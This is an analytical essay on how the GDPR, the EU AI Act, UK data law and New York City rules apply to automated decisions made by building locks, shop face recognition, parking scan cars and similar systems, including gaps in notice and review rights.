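A window-blind controller that measures only sunlight uses no personal data, so the GDPR doesn't apply. If it follows a fixed threshold that a person chose, it probably isn't an AI system under the AI Act either. Even a learning controller wouldn't be high-risk just because it moves blinds, since under the Omnibus, automation or convenience alone doesn't make something a safety component.

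A worker with the sun in their eyes may have a better argument under a 1990 EU directive on work with display screens. The directive requires windows to have suitable adjustable coverings that reduce daylight at the workstation. An employer could argue that an automatic blind is adjustable, but the worker could reply that a blind nobody at the desk can adjust doesn't serve the directive's purpose. Either way, the worker has a claim to protection from glare but no right to learn why the blind moved.

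A landlord who installs a face-recognition door lock has to tell residents about the face data when they enrol, and needs a valid legal ground for using them. Consent is a doubtful ground if residents who refuse have no other way in. If there is no guard, the decision to refuse entry is fully automated, so the dispute under Article 22 is about whether its effect is significant enough. A minute's delay is probably too minor, but a night outside in winter could well be significant.

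Grace could also struggle to get evidence, because the log may not name her. The GDPR limits access rights when an operator can't identify the person. She could still give the landlord the exact time and ask them to find the entry.

The AI Act would probably not help her in 2027 either. It exempts systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, such as a lock that checks a resident's face after they show a fob. A lock that compares a face with those of everyone enrolled is harder to classify. It might count as *remote* identification if the camera recognised people as they walked up, without their doing anything.

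Retailers can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because employees check each alert and decide whether to act. A customer can answer, by analogy with SCHUFA, that an employee who ejects everyone the software flags is drawing strongly on its result. The outcome would depend on what the employee did, and the retailer has most of the evidence. A customer who was treated as a thief and excluded from several shops would have a good argument that the effect was significant.

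The system itself may also be unlawful, even if no one has appealed against its decisions. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over cameras meant to recognise people whom courts had banned from its stores. Such a ruling protects every customer, including those who never learn that the software scanned them.

From December 2027, Article 14 of the AI Act will require at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a new remote identification system before the operator acts on it. This should reduce false matches. It wouldn't have helped Byron Long, who was correctly matched but falsely accused. It might not have helped Warren Rajah either, because the alert was for someone else, and two people could have confirmed it correctly before staff approached him by mistake.

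**The parking fine.** Dutch administrative and tax law gives the driver a right to object and then to go to court, whether or not the city used AI, and even if an inspector approved the fine. If the inspector approved almost everything, Article 22 might also apply, but the driver can appeal whether or not it does.

The city has to justify the fine, but the driver may not get an explanation of the software. A scan car that reads number plates doesn't clearly fit any use in Annex III, so the postponed duties probably won't change what the letter includes. The city may put information about the filming on the car and the city website instead, so a driver who reads only the letter would miss it.

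### Britain and New York

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules that came into force on 5 February 2026. They allow significant automated decisions in more circumstances, but still tightly restrict those that rely on biometric or other sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make further rules about what meaningful involvement means.

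Where the new rules apply, the operator must tell people about significant automated decisions it has made about them, and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Telling people about a decision could be more useful than a general sign about a camera. However, a shop would still argue that its staff made the decision to remove someone.

Since 19 June 2026, organisations in the UK must also help people to complain about the use of their data, acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay. This right applies whether or not a decision was automated. A recorded message like the one Clayton reached would not be enough by itself, but an acknowledgement within 30 days would still come too late to help a customer at the shop door.

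New York City's rules are simpler because nobody has to show that a decision was automated or significant. Since July 2021, shops, restaurants and entertainment venues that collect customers' biometric data have had to put a clear sign near every customer entrance. These businesses may not sell or profit from the data. A customer can sue for $500 over a missing sign, but first has to find out about the face recognition some other way, notify the business in writing and give it 30 days to fix the problem.

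A separate city law on tenants' data covers apartment buildings with electronic entry systems. Landlords must get a tenant's express consent before collecting data for such a system, provide a privacy policy in plain language, and generally delete entry records within 90 days. If this law had existed in 2019, it would have supported the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers who didn't want their landlord to scan their faces.

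Neither law gives people a general right to have a person review an automated refusal. The 90-day limit protects tenants' privacy, but a tenant who complains after four months about repeated refusals may find that the records are gone. The AI Act instead requires records from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. New York tenants have clearer rights before enrolment than many European tenants, but European tenants may have better arguments after a serious refusal.

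### Where people lose protection

A decision may be too minor for Article 22 to cover, even if it is repeated often. In the invented apartment complex, the lock refused each of 80 households between five and six times a week. A court that considered each refusal separately might find none of them significant, although together they make it hard to live there. Article 22 refers to "a decision", and it is unclear how far a court would consider the refusals together.

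When a utility locks its customers' thermostats, a few degrees may be a nuisance to one customer and dangerous to another with a heart condition, but both get the same command. In Europe, the second customer would have the stronger claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, provided the utility used personal data. The AI Act might not help. The law firm Steptoe notes that Article 86 of the Act excludes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

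Human involvement can also remove rights. An operator that has an employee approve results may take its decisions out of Article 22, even if the affected person never gets to speak to that employee. European guidance and the new UK wording both require the involvement to be meaningful, but someone who receives a fine can't tell how long the reviewer looked at the photo.

Even a careful reviewer can miss a fact outside the image, as happened with the traffic cameras. A driver fined this way needs a review just as much as one fined automatically by software. Article 86 suits this situation better than the GDPR does because it covers decisions based on an AI system's output even when a person makes them. AlgoSoc suggests that it may fill a considerable gap in the GDPR's protection.

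But a provider can argue that its system isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. AlgoSoc warns that this exception could let systems avoid the safeguards. The Omnibus kept the provider's duty to document its assessment that a system isn't high-risk, but removed the short summary of the grounds from the public database. Regulators can still request the full assessment, but affected people will have less information about the provider's reasons.

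Most of these rights belong to individuals, but some harms are visible only across a group. A tenant may know that the door system denied her entry, but not that it denies entry to residents of one background three times as often as others. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can help, because the AI Act lets them request documents through the market surveillance authority. The GDPR also lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and member states can allow such organisations to act without that authorisation.

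Some group decisions use no personal data. Suppose a city dims the street lights in one district because anonymous counts show few people there after 10 p.m. The residents may feel less safe, but the GDPR gives them no right to an explanation, since the city hasn't processed data about any identifiable resident. They could still challenge the policy before the city council.

People can use the other rights only if they already know what happened. They have to know which organisation to ask for their data, and they have to suspect that a high-risk system was involved before they can request an explanation under Article 86. Article 26's duty to inform people should solve part of this problem, but it won't apply until December 2027 and won't cover everyone. Until then, a person who thinks the lock is broken will probably try to get it repaired rather than contest a decision.

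### Would wider duties help?

Operators can reasonably object that more duties would cost money without helping many people. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only bought time. She criticises the Act as a whole, but her argument would apply even more strongly to a law that extended its duties to blinds and thermostats. A small landlord, for example, might go back to metal keys rather than pay for legal advice about a smart lock.

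More notices could also make each one less effective. The Commission's guidelines warn of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see all the time. Dutch scan cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year, so a message about every scan would mean roughly 700,000 to a million messages a day. Nearly all would tell drivers that nothing had happened, and people who already overlook signs on the street would soon ignore these messages too.

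These are good arguments against announcing everything, but they are much weaker against giving notice when a decision harms someone. Dutch cities already send a letter with every parking fine, so mentioning the scan car and linking to the photos would cost very little per letter. A shop would need to give written notice only when staff remove someone. The office blind could have a label with the facilities office's phone number, which hardly needs a new law.

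Better notice would probably lead to more objections, and cities would have to pay people to handle them. But people also lose money when wrong decisions go undisputed. The Dutch data protection authority assumes that one in every 11 parking fines is wrong but paid anyway. With three to five million fines a year at about €80 each, drivers would lose roughly €22 million to €36 million a year. The true number of such fines is unknown, but when a city saves money by keeping objections low, some people pay fines they don't owe.

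An explanation can also help someone who doesn't want to understand the software. People often need one before they can claim compensation or go to court, according to a manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). A driver who learns that a camera misread another car's dented plate as theirs can object with just a photo of that car, without knowing how the software reads letters.
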